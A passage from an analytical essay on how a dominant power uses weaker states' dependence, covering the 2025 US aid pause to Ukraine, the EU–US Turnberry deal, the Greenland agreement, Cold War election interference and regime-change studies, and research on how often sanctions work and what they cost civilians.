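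Ukraine's worst defeat of those days came in Kursk, a Russian border region where it had seized territory in August 2024. Russian troops broke through there around 7 March, some by crawling through a disused gas pipeline, and Moscow announced the recapture of the main town, Sudzha, on 13 March. The pause probably sped up the loss of a position that was already failing. The timing suggests that it contributed, but Ukraine had already lost more than half of the territory it had taken, and Russian drones had been hitting its troops' main supply road for weeks. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the fighting, said a direct link was unclear. Ukraine's lines elsewhere did not collapse. A stronger conclusion would require records of how many rocket strikes Ukraine called off for lack of data.

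Kyiv's position changed in two steps. On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable and offered a truce in the air and at sea if Russia did the same. French president Emmanuel Macron had proposed something similar two days earlier, before the pause began, so American pressure may have had little to do with the offer. On 11 March, in a joint statement issued in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted a full 30-day ceasefire, including on land, without first getting security guarantees. In the same statement, the United States agreed to restore military aid and intelligence sharing, as Pavliuk (2025) reported in *US ends pause in military aid and intelligence sharing following Jeddah meeting*. Both had fully resumed by 13 March, according to Euromaidan Press' *US resumes intelligence sharing and military aid to Ukraine* (2025).

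Dependence explains Ukraine's concession better than the alternatives. Ukraine dropped a condition it had defended in public ten days earlier, and in return it got back only what it had before the quarrel. Shared interest explains part of the result, since Ukraine wanted the war to end. Its acceptance also depended on Russia agreeing, and Russia replied with conditions of its own, so Kyiv never had to carry out the concession. Ukraine also gained by showing Washington which side was refusing. Ukrainian records from 4 to 10 March could show how far its leaders would have gone without the pause in US aid.

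In November 2025 the United States tried again, presenting a 28-point peace plan that would have had Ukraine give up land it still held. Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons again if Kyiv did not accept within days. Ukraine instead negotiated in Geneva, where several of the points it disliked most were removed or postponed. By then European governments were paying for the American arms Ukraine received, so a cut-off would also have cost American manufacturers sales. Ukraine may have held firmer this time because it had better alternatives, but the United States was also demanding much more, and governments may be less willing to give up territory than a negotiating condition.

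### Starlink

Ukraine's army also relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Drone pilots use it to send video to artillery crews, and units use it to talk where Russia has destroyed or jammed other networks. By early 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 working terminals. Poland had supplied more than 20,000 of them and was paying about $50 million a year in fees.

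Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk denied it. On 9 March, during the pause in American intelligence sharing, he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned the service off, but that he would never do so. The service kept running, so nobody has observed what a complete cut-off would do.

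Ukraine had almost nothing to replace Starlink with. Eutelsat, a French satellite company, had fewer than 1,000 terminals there that April, so Starlink had about 98% of the two companies' terminals. Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that at that share, even a small rival would sharply reduce leverage.

Starlink, which both armies in Ukraine came to rely on, differs from the intelligence pause because a private company runs it and could cut off either side. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to switch off coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry began to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. Ukrainian troops soon regained some ground in the south.

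### The EU–US trade deal

Nobody in Washington publicly threatened to withhold military protection during the trade talks of 2025. If reliance on that protection affected the result, it did so in the way Hirschman described, because each side knew what it and the other would lose from a break.

Trump had threatened a 30% tariff on goods from the European Union from 1 August 2025. On 27 July, at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland, he and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on 15% for most of them. The EU would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the United States kept its 50% tariff on steel, aluminium and copper, as Thompson Hine (2025), an American law firm, explained. Another law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *EU and US Publish Joint Statement on Framework for Trade Negotiations* (2025), lists the other commitments in the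 August text:

- purchases of $750 billion of American energy through 2028
- purchases of $40 billion of American AI chips
- an expected $600 billion of investment by European companies in the United States
- a plan to buy substantially more American military equipment.

Some of these commitments may go largely unfulfilled. The EU bought roughly $80 billion of American energy in 2024 and would have to triple that to meet the target, and the Commission cannot order private companies to buy or invest.

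European officials said openly that security had influenced them. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters the day after the deal that the talks had also been about security and Ukraine. Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade official, said in August that Europe had a land war on its continent and depended completely on the United States, and that member governments had not been willing to risk escalation. These statements are unusually direct evidence of dependence. But both officials were defending a deal that many Europeans thought humiliating, which gave them a reason to emphasize Europe's need for American protection rather than admit to negotiating badly.

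Other countries' tariff rates varied more with their trade surpluses than with their need for American protection, which suggests that trade mattered more than security. Japan and South Korea, which both host American troops, also got 15%. Switzerland, which has no American guarantee, got 39% at first and 15% that November, after its companies promised $200 billion of investment. Britain relies on the United States for its nuclear missiles but got 10%, probably because its trade in goods with the United States is roughly balanced. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024 and bought about €335 billion, so it had more to lose from a tariff war than the United States did, whether or not American troops were in Europe.

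Germany and Italy wanted a quick deal, while France wanted a tougher line. Either trade or security could explain this split, because Germany and Italy sell more to the United States than France does, but they also host large American bases and have no nuclear weapons of their own. The private positions of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania would be a better test, since these countries sell little to the United States and fear Russia most. If they pushed hard for acceptance, security probably mattered a great deal.

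Washington's position weakened on 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled on the emergency law that Trump had used for most of his tariffs. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, said in the Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation* (2026) that the US could no longer use a key instrument for negotiating and carrying out the deal, and the committee put its work on hold. Parliament still approved the deal in June by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026). Member states followed on 25 June, ahead of Trump's 4 July deadline (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026).

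The EU's decision to go ahead is consistent with reliance on American protection, but it may also reflect the tariffs Washington could still impose under other laws, including the one behind the 50% duty on metals. Business also wanted the matter closed, and BusinessEurope and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the deal for the predictability it gave companies. That shows a shared interest in avoiding a tariff war, but it doesn't mean European exporters wanted a 15% tariff, since they had paid only a few per cent on average before 2025.

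### Greenland, January 2026

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. Trump wanted the United States to own Greenland and argued that Denmark could not protect it. In January 2026 he would not rule out force. He also suggested that the United States might leave NATO over the dispute, according to *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026). Denmark therefore faced the possible loss of its protector as well as a demand for its territory.

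Several allies sent small numbers of troops to Greenland for a Danish exercise. On 17 January Trump announced a 10% tariff on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain from 1 February. DW (2026) reported that the rate could rise to 25% if there was no deal on Greenland by 1 June. The eight governments replied the next day that they stood "in full solidarity" with Denmark and Greenland. *Major U.S. allies in western Europe warn of ‘dangerous downward spiral’* (Dazio, Leicester and Cook, 2026) reported that even politicians close to Trump objected, including Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who called the tariffs a mistake.

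The EU had two ways to hit back:

- **Tariffs on American goods.** It had approved these in 2025 and suspended them after Turnberry. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, valued the affected imports at €95 billion and noted that the suspension would lapse on 7 February unless the Commission extended it.
- **The Anti-Coercion Instrument.** This law of 2023, which the EU had never used, could restrict American companies' access to the European market.

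According to Euronews (2026), France wanted to consider using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, while German chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europeans wanted to avoid escalation but could retaliate. The European Parliament suspended work on the Turnberry deal.

On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. Hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs and announced the "framework of a future deal". His threats had just caused the sharpest fall in share prices in three months, and he acknowledged the markets' discomfort (Holland and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump rules out force, tariffs, says Greenland deal framework reached*). EU leaders met the next day but could not agree to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Radio Moldova, 2026, *European leaders split over retaliatory tariffs following Trump's Greenland pivot*).

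Europe therefore had imposed no penalties when Trump backed down. The fall in share prices is more likely to have been the immediate cause of his retreat, though investors were partly reacting to the prospect of European retaliation. Trump had also withdrawn or softened many earlier threats, so he may have meant the demand as an opening bid.

Months of quiet talks followed. American officials wanted three new bases in southern Greenland and proposed making them sovereign American territory, according to a BBC report summarised by High North News. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, called giving up any land a red line, but said he could accept a larger American presence. On 22 September he, Trump and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, signed an agreement in New York. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November and Denmark's approved it unanimously on 19 November,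 according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Folketing approves Greenland agreement with the US* (2026).

| | Before 2026 | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Danish, with Greenlandic self-government | Unchanged |
| American bases | One, at Pituffik | Pituffik may grow; new sites at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig; others possible |
| Duration | As long as the North Atlantic Treaty lasts | No end date |
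| If Greenland becomes independent | Not settled | The new state stays in NATO and takes over Denmark's obligations |
| Outside powers | Left to Denmark and Greenland | No non-NATO bases; limits on some investment from outside NATO and the EU |

Trump said the deal gave the United States permanent control over Greenland's security, while The Irish Times ran the headline *Trump once vowed to 'own' Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026). Both descriptions have some basis. Denmark refused the main demand and kept its territory, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the dependence explanation. But a future Greenlandic state will start with a foreign policy that Washington helped settle.

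Much of the rest of the agreement may reflect shared interest. The old pact already let the United States send more troops if it informed the Danish and Greenlandic authorities first, according to AFP's *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defence pact* (2026). Denmark had also worried for years about Chinese investment in Greenland. The unanimous vote in Copenhagen is weaker evidence than it looks, because members of parliament were comparing the agreement with the threats of January as well as the old pact. The best measure of what the threats achieved would be the difference between the final text and what Denmark was prepared to offer in December 2025.

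Under the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official text of the *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the United States "may establish additional defense areas", but the parties must settle the details by mutual agreement. If they have not done so within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the article names no further step. On paper, Denmark and Greenland can withhold agreement indefinitely. Whether they could do so in practice will be unclear until the United States proposes a base they do not want.

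## Interference in the politics of weaker states

In the disputes over Ukraine, trade and Greenland, the United States pressured governments it had not chosen. A dominant power can also try to choose the government, by helping a party win an election, backing a coup or sending troops. In theory, it should need fewer threats to influence leaders who owe it their jobs. Famous operations, such as the 1953 coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, are a poor guide to the rest, so researchers have built datasets from declassified American files, congressional inquiries and notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled out of Russia.

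### Elections

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) lists the confirmed cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately acted, at some risk or expense to itself, to help or hurt one side in another country's election. The list includes secret campaign funding and public threats to cut off aid, but not friendly meetings with a candidate. It contains 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones. They took place in about one in nine of the 937 competitive national elections in those years, and voters did not know about nearly two-thirds of them at the time.

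The United States intervened most often in two of its allies, Italy (eight times) and Japan (five). The Soviet Union intervened most often in West Germany, an American ally (five times).

Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimates how much this help changed election results by adding foreign interventions to a standard model, which predicts a ruling party's vote share from its previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and similar factors. Across 698 elections in 121 countries, help from a great power raised the favoured side's share by about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 5.6). Open interventions raised it by about 5.4 points. Secret ones raised it by about 2.3 points, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

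Levin explains the difference by arguing that a great power can promise or threaten voters with more than any local politician can, but only if it does so openly. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), Washington threatened in 1976 to expel Italy from NATO if the Communists won. Such a threat relies on the country's dependence but targets voters rather than ministers.

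These estimates would be too high if great powers backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Levin thinks this is unlikely, because a candidate who is sure of winning has little reason to accept help that creates obligations and could embarrass them. In Venezuela in 1958, for example, a leading candidate turned down American help because he expected to win. Levin also repeated the analysis on 139 elections, chosen so that those with and without interference were as similar as possible in economic growth and other respects, and found a slightly larger effect of 3.5 points.

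That method, called matching, can only account for things the researcher has measured, which don't include an embassy's private polls. One of Levin's own results suggests that the choice of candidate matters. In ten interventions that combined open and secret help, the favoured side did about ten points worse than the model predicted. He suspects that these candidates were so weak that they needed every kind of help. By the same reasoning, foreign help could look more useful than it was when the candidates were strong, so the three-point estimate, though the best available, may be too high.

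### Coups, rebels and invasions

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used American archives to count US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. US-backed candidates or forces took power in 25 of the covert cases (39%) and four of the overt ones. Her list includes secret election funding, so it overlaps with Levin's.

Success depended heavily on the method. Nine of thirteen attempted coups removed the government, while only four of thirty-five attempts to arm dissidents did. American-backed parties won in about three-quarters of the sixteen election operations, but O'Rourke notes that many were already leading in the polls.

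Success also depended on whose ally the target was. The United States replaced the government in about 70% of its attempts against its own allies, 43% of those against non-aligned countries and 10% of those against Soviet allies. The American allies were often weak states with no ties to Moscow. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the American armed forces were on average 217 times larger than the target's. Soviet security services protected Moscow's allies, and the United States would not risk a war by sending much more help to those governments' opponents.

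An alliance with the United States may therefore have protected a country from others while leaving its government more exposed to American interference. But the 70% figure is partly inflated by friendly parties in countries such as Italy and Japan that might have won without American money. Most operations did not aim to spread democracy, and in 44 of the 64 covert attempts Washington supported authoritarian forces.

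### What the interference bought

If a dominant power gains control by changing a government, it should see some benefit in trade. The economists Daniel Berger, William Easterly, Nathan Nunn and Shanker Satyanath tested this in *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013). They compared countries' trade in the years between 1947 and 1989 when the CIA had installed their leader or was helping to keep one in power with the same countries' trade in other years. Their imports from the United States were roughly 30% higher during the interventions, while their exports to the United States did not change.

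A new leader might buy more American goods because of shared beliefs or because American aid paid for them. Berger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations from political influence in several ways:

- If the cause were cheaper trade between the two countries, exports to the United States should have risen too.
- If it were a general turn towards the West, imports from America's allies should also have risen.
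- If buyers had simply discovered good products, the increase should have come in industries where American firms were strong. It came mostly where they were relatively uncompetitive.
- American loans and grants did not account for the increase.

The researchers concluded that foreign governments were buying the goods directly. This is some of the clearest evidence that client states lost out, because a government that buys uncompetitive goods as a favour probably pays too much for them. The study's main weakness is that the CIA did not choose countries at random, so its operations may have coincided with other changes that the tests could not detect.

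O'Rourke found no effect of covert regime change on later trade with the United States. This conflicts less than it seems to with the study by Berger and colleagues, which counted only the years when a CIA-backed leader was in office. O'Rourke included failed attempts and followed countries for up to twenty years. The trade gains that Berger and colleagues found may have been real but ended when the leader fell.

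Votes at the United Nations show a similar pattern. *Will you still love me tomorrow?* (Levin, 2021) found that countries voted more like the United States after a successful American electoral intervention, but only while the leader it had helped was in power. Soviet and Russian interventions had no significant effect on voting.

### Aid for temporary members of the Security Council

A dominant power can also pay for cooperation without changing who governs. The United Nations Security Council can authorise sanctions and wars. Ten of its fifteen members are temporary, elected for two years and barred from immediate re-election. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid each country received while on the council with the aid it received at other times.

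American aid rose by 59% while a country held a seat on the UN Security Council, and aid from the United Nations rose by 8%. For the average developing country, the American increase was about $16 million a year, or about $45 million in years when the council made a lot of news and a vote was presumably worth more.

Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the UN Security Council and fell back after it left. This timing helps to rule out shared interest as the explanation, since a government's sympathies seldom change for just the two years of its term. But the study measured payments rather than votes, and some countries may have taken money to vote as they would have anyway. Others refused to vote as the United States wanted. Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990, and the United States then cut its aid.

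Balci (2022), in *Do Gladiators Fight for Their Masters?*, studied votes in the UN Security Council between 1946 and 1965. In 11 cases known from the archives, American diplomats campaigned to get particular countries elected. In 1954, for example, they worked to keep Sweden out of the race so that the more firmly anti-communist Belgium could win. The members they backed voted against the United States less often than others did, even after Balci allowed for alliances and for how each country voted in the General Assembly. The result is fragile because it rests on only 11 cases, and it was no longer statistically significant in one test that used different voting data.

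The extra aid may not have benefited the weaker country's people. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010) that elected members had slower economic growth, less democracy and less press freedom over the next four years than comparable countries that were not elected. The effects were stronger in autocracies. One possible reason is that aid helps a ruler stay in office without serving the public.

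### Why installed leaders disobey

A leader put in power from abroad has to satisfy both the foreign backer and the people at home. Downes and O'Rourke (2018), in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, argue that the two usually want different things. The previous government often had strong domestic or strategic reasons to resist the foreign power, and its replacement has the same reasons. They cite a poll in which 81% of Iranians called developing the country's nuclear programme very important, so even a democratic Iran might have kept it.

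O'Rourke found that the installed leaders who served American interests for a long time were those who still needed American aid to survive. This dependence made them look like puppets, which strengthened their opponents. About half of the governments that came to power through covert American operations later fell to assassination, war, revolution or a coup.

Some leaders invite foreign interference. Savage's *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations* gives the example of Eduard Shevardnadze, who took power in Georgia in 1992 and faced an uprising by supporters of the president he had replaced. He accepted Russian military bases and brought Georgia into the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics. In return, Russia helped him defeat the rebels, but it continued to support separatists in two other regions. Savage finds that politicians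 are most willing to give up sovereignty where holding office is the best way to get rich.

In *Indirect Rule*, Lake (2024) uses the term for an arrangement in which a group inside the client state adopts the dominant state's preferred policies in exchange for that state's support. This complicates the defence of hegemony as a bargain that weaker states accept, because the group that agrees to the bargain may keep most of the benefits while the rest of the country bears the burdens.

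The consequences for target countries could be severe. O'Rourke compared countries in the ten years after a covert American attempt at regime change with countries that had not been targeted.

| Chance within ten years | No covert attempt | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing of civilians by the state | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

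The United States often intervened in countries that were already unstable or hostile, so these raw figures exaggerate the damage. When O'Rourke matched the targets with similar countries, failed attempts were still associated with significantly more of all three outcomes. Successful attempts no longer had a clear effect on any of them, and they did not measurably improve relations with the United States.

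Downes and O'Rourke (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, which covers interventions by many states between 1816 and 2000. Installing a new leader without changing the country's institutions made military disputes between the two states more likely over the next ten years. Changing the institutions as well made no clear difference, and only restoring a former leader reduced disputes.

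Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, accepts that regime change seldom brings peace but doubts that it harms relations much. The estimated increases were between half a percentage point and two points a year, but an extra two points every year adds up to about an 18% chance over a decade. Hashimoto's more serious objection is that states rarely overthrow governments they get on with, so regime change will look more harmful than it is if the data do not fully capture the earlier hostility. The study also left out failed overt attempts because nobody had a full list of them.

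Regime change after a war may work better. Hashimoto, Nigel Lo and Dan Reiter had earlier found that peace between former enemies lasted longer when the victor imposed a new government. In *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, published by E-International Relations, Reiter writes that this keeps the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers, but warns that it can destroy the defeated state's ability to govern. A defeated country may stay peaceful because it is too weak to fight, which gives the victor a kind of control but not a useful ally.

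### One dominant power instead of two

Most of these data come from the Cold War, when two powers competed for the same countries. The low success rate against Soviet allies suggests that protection by a rival power was a strong defence. A dominant power without a rival should therefore find it easier to remove governments.

But a dominant power without a rival also has less reason to interfere or to pay for loyalty. Many American operations aimed to stop a country from joining the Soviet side, and the United States stopped most aid to Pakistan once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Rivalry was not the only motive, though. O'Rourke traces American interventions in Latin America to a policy of regional dominance that began in 1823, long before the Soviet Union existed. Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposite sides, so each usually acted without being prompted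 by the other's interference.

The years after 1991 are the closest thing to a test of how one state's dominance affects its interference in others. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended Levin's earlier data to 2014 and found no change in the effect of interventions on election results. But during the Cold War, the United States acted secretly in more than nine out of ten attempts at regime change, partly to avoid retaliation. Afterwards, with no superpower to oppose it, it openly used force in Afghanistan in 2001, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011.

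Those governments fell quickly, but the United States did not gain lasting control. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, and Iraq's parliament voted in 2020 to expel foreign troops, although the vote was not binding and American forces stayed. The lack of a rival seems to have made it easier to overthrow governments, but it does not seem to have made their successors more obedient.

None of these datasets covers interference abroad by China, a growing rival to the United States. Levin left China out because its archives are closed. Nobody can yet say whether Chinese interference gets better results, or whether having China as an alternative protects governments from American interference as the Soviet Union once did.

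## Sanctions: how often they work and whom they bind

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or aid that one government uses to change another's behaviour. Dominant powers use them far more often than coups or invasions. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, reports that in 2023 the United States had sanctions in force against governments, companies or individuals in 113 countries. The United States accounts for almost half of all cases in most years, and the European Union, the next most frequent user, for about a tenth. Scholars have recorded well over a thousand cases, which form the largest body of evidence on whether economic pressure makes governments comply.

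### How researchers count success

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues define a sanction as a government's deliberate withdrawal of normal trade or financial relations, or a threat to withdraw them, for foreign-policy ends. They studied 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the government using sanctions) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a result of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both.

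Haiti's military ruler, Raoul Cédras, left power in 1994, as Washington wanted, so the case earned a 4 for its result. But the sanctions earned only a 1, because they drove desperate Haitians to leave for the United States. Multiplying the two gives a score of 4, which counts as a failure. The sanctions against apartheid in South Africa score 12.

Hufbauer and colleagues counted 204 episodes, splitting some long cases into phases. By this measure 70 of them, or 34%, succeeded. The success rate was 51% for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, but 31% for changing a regime and 21% for stopping a minor military adventure.

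*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset, TIES, which covers 1,412 cases, nearly half of them trade disputes. In 567 cases the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate depends on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and on how one treats the 388 cases with no known outcome.

The most comprehensive collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, now in its fourth release (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025). It leaves out threats and judges success mainly by what the sender's officials said when they lifted the sanctions. The New York Times (2022) reported that, by this measure, senders at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35%.

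| Dataset | Cases | Bare threats included? | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174, from 1914 to 2000 | Some | Goal at least partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | Yes | Target gives in, partly or fully | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of those with a known outcome |
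| TIES, broad definition | The same | Yes | As above, or a negotiated settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547, from 1950 to 2023 | No | Sender announces full or partial success | About half of stated goals |

*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the academic consensus at a success rate of about 40%. The rates in the table vary largely because definitions of success differ. A settlement in which both sides make concessions counts as a success in one row but not in another.

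All these figures rely on judgement. Two TIES coders might give the same settlement quite different scores out of ten, although they usually agreed on which side had done better. Officials who lift sanctions have a reason to say the sanctions worked. Governments seldom lift them, so many cases have no outcome yet. At the end of 2023, 95% of the sanctions that began in the 2020s were still in force.

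The political scientist Robert Pape, then at Dartmouth College, reached a much lower figure in 1997 when he re-examined an earlier edition of the Hufbauer study, which had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he accepted only five of the successes, which would be a rate of about 4%. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled eighteen of the others, that the target never made the concession in eight, and that six were trade disputes. He thought the last three were too unclear to judge.

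Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). They were partly asking different questions, since Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped. For the dependency argument, Pape is right to exclude cases decided by military force, because we can learn little from them about economic reliance. But he also excludes trade disputes, even though a weaker country that changes its trade policy under threat has still complied.

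### Threats that succeed

Success rates that count only imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in to a threat, the selection effect described at the start. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, targets change their policies in more than half of cases when threats are included.

The TIES figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Under the broad definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before the sender had imposed anything. The success rate was 46% in cases that stopped at a threat and 37% in cases where sanctions followed. The gap is smaller than the theory might suggest, probably because both sides bluff. Some targets ignore a threat, hoping the sender will drop it, and many senders do.

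TIES includes only recorded threats, so it misses governments that gave way before being threatened. But researchers cannot assume that such cases are common, since most governments that do not build nuclear weapons or invade their neighbours do not want to.

Felbermayr and colleagues found possible evidence of these missing cases. Since the 1990s, large countries have been more likely to sanction much smaller countries than ones of similar size. Before the 1970s, they were slightly less likely to do so. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that small countries used to give in to threats, and that global trade has since given them other partners and more reason to hold out. A simpler explanation is that large countries now often sanction a few individuals or companies, which costs the sender little.

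The American record is consistent with their suggestion. In Cato Unbound's online debate *About this Issue*, Hufbauer reported that when the United States acted alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 and 11 of 54 from 1970 to 2014. Targets may have had better alternatives in the later period, but Washington may also have chosen harder cases.

### Why friends give in more than enemies

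If dependence produces compliance, governments close to the state imposing sanctions (the sender) should give in more often than its enemies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner tested this idea in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). He argued that a target considers what it would lose if the dispute dragged on and whether giving in would weaken it in future disputes. An ally expects few serious disputes with the sender, so it mainly considers what it would lose in the current one. An adversary expects the sender to exploit any concession, so it holds out even when its losses are large.

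A government is willing to sanction an adversary because weakening a rival is worth some lost trade, but it hesitates to sanction a friend unless the friend has much more to lose than it does. Governments are therefore quickest to sanction adversaries, the countries least likely to concede.

Hufbauer's data fit this prediction. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes when the two countries had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral and 18% when they were hostile. The friendly cases include some that earlier sections described, such as American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan over nuclear weapons.

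These figures are among the best evidence for the fourth step of the dependency argument, that client states give way, but they don't show why. Friends trade more with the sender and so have more to lose, but they may also agree with much of what it wants. Senders probably ask less of them, and modest goals succeed more often. Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the goal and the cost to the target, and still found that earlier relations mattered. That favours Drezner's explanation, in which trust matters as well as exposure.

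Friendly governments are less likely to comply when sanctions target another country. In the same Cato Unbound debate, the political scientist Bryan Early described almost a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He looked for "sanctions busters", countries that greatly increased their trade with the target. A single sanctions buster made American sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to be sanctions busters. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain all traded with Cuba despite the American embargo.

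### What sanctions cost ordinary people

The success rates leave out what happens to people in the target country. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) tried to measure this in *Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*. From death rates by age in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, they estimated that unilateral sanctions, meaning those without United Nations backing, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, which they compare with the death toll of armed conflict.

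Countries under sanctions often have wars, coups or failing economies, which also kill people. The researchers used several methods to separate these causes:

- They gave more weight to the unsanctioned countries that most resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They followed death rates before and after sanctions began, to see whether the rise came first.
- They tested whether sanctions predicted later deaths or deaths predicted later sanctions.
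- They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make sanctions more likely but should not affect health in any other way.

Death rates under sanctions rose by about 9% for children under five and by about 2.4% for people aged 60 to 80. In a country where 50 of every 1,000 children would otherwise die before the age of five, a 9% rise means about 54 would die. American sanctions and economic sanctions had the strongest effects. The study found no statistical evidence that United Nations sanctions raised mortality.

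The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 368,000 to 761,000 deaths a year. It accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that the methods failed to remove the effects of war and misgovernment. The result for the United Nations could mean that its sanctions do less harm, perhaps because many are arms embargoes. It could also mean that the estimate for unilateral sanctions reflects something else about the countries that the United States chooses to sanction.

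Weisbrot had faced this criticism before. In 2019 he and the economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that American sanctions had caused 40,000 deaths in Venezuela within about a year. Dany Bahar and colleagues at the Brookings Institution replied that living conditions had been deteriorating well before the financial sanctions of August 2017. Weisbrot's institute, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, has long campaigned against American sanctions. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, an earlier review from the center, points out that researchers have studied the effects on people much less than the effects on governments.

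Estimates of deaths from sanctions can be wrong, as happened with Iraq. In the 1990s many people believed that United Nations sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children, partly because of a large survey in 1999. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli found in 2017 that later surveys showed no such rise in child deaths, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 data.

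Sanctions probably cause many deaths, but the estimate of 564,000 is much less certain than its precision suggests. Even if the true number is a fraction of that, refusing a dominant power's demands can badly harm a population that has no say in the decision. Hufbauer found that sanctions succeeded in 27% of episodes against autocracies and 47% against democracies. He argues that autocrats can shift the pain onto people without power, which would help explain how sanctions can do great harm and still fail.

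### European companies and Iran

Sanctions do less damage when other countries keep trading with the target. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24%, relative to its trade with others. Trade with China, India and Turkey became easier and may have made up the loss. China and India bought close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021.

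Iran also moved much of its trade to other countries, especially China. In their 2020 account of the database, Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues estimate that sanctions had reduced Iran's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 55%. Because of the shift to other trading partners, they estimate that ending the sanctions would raise Iranian incomes by only about 4.2%.

Washington therefore also puts pressure on third countries. One of the two main ways American law reaches foreign companies is through dollar payments. Most international payments in dollars pass through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and is usually in New York. A French bank that sends a dollar payment for a sanctioned customer may thus break American law on American soil. BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for doing this.

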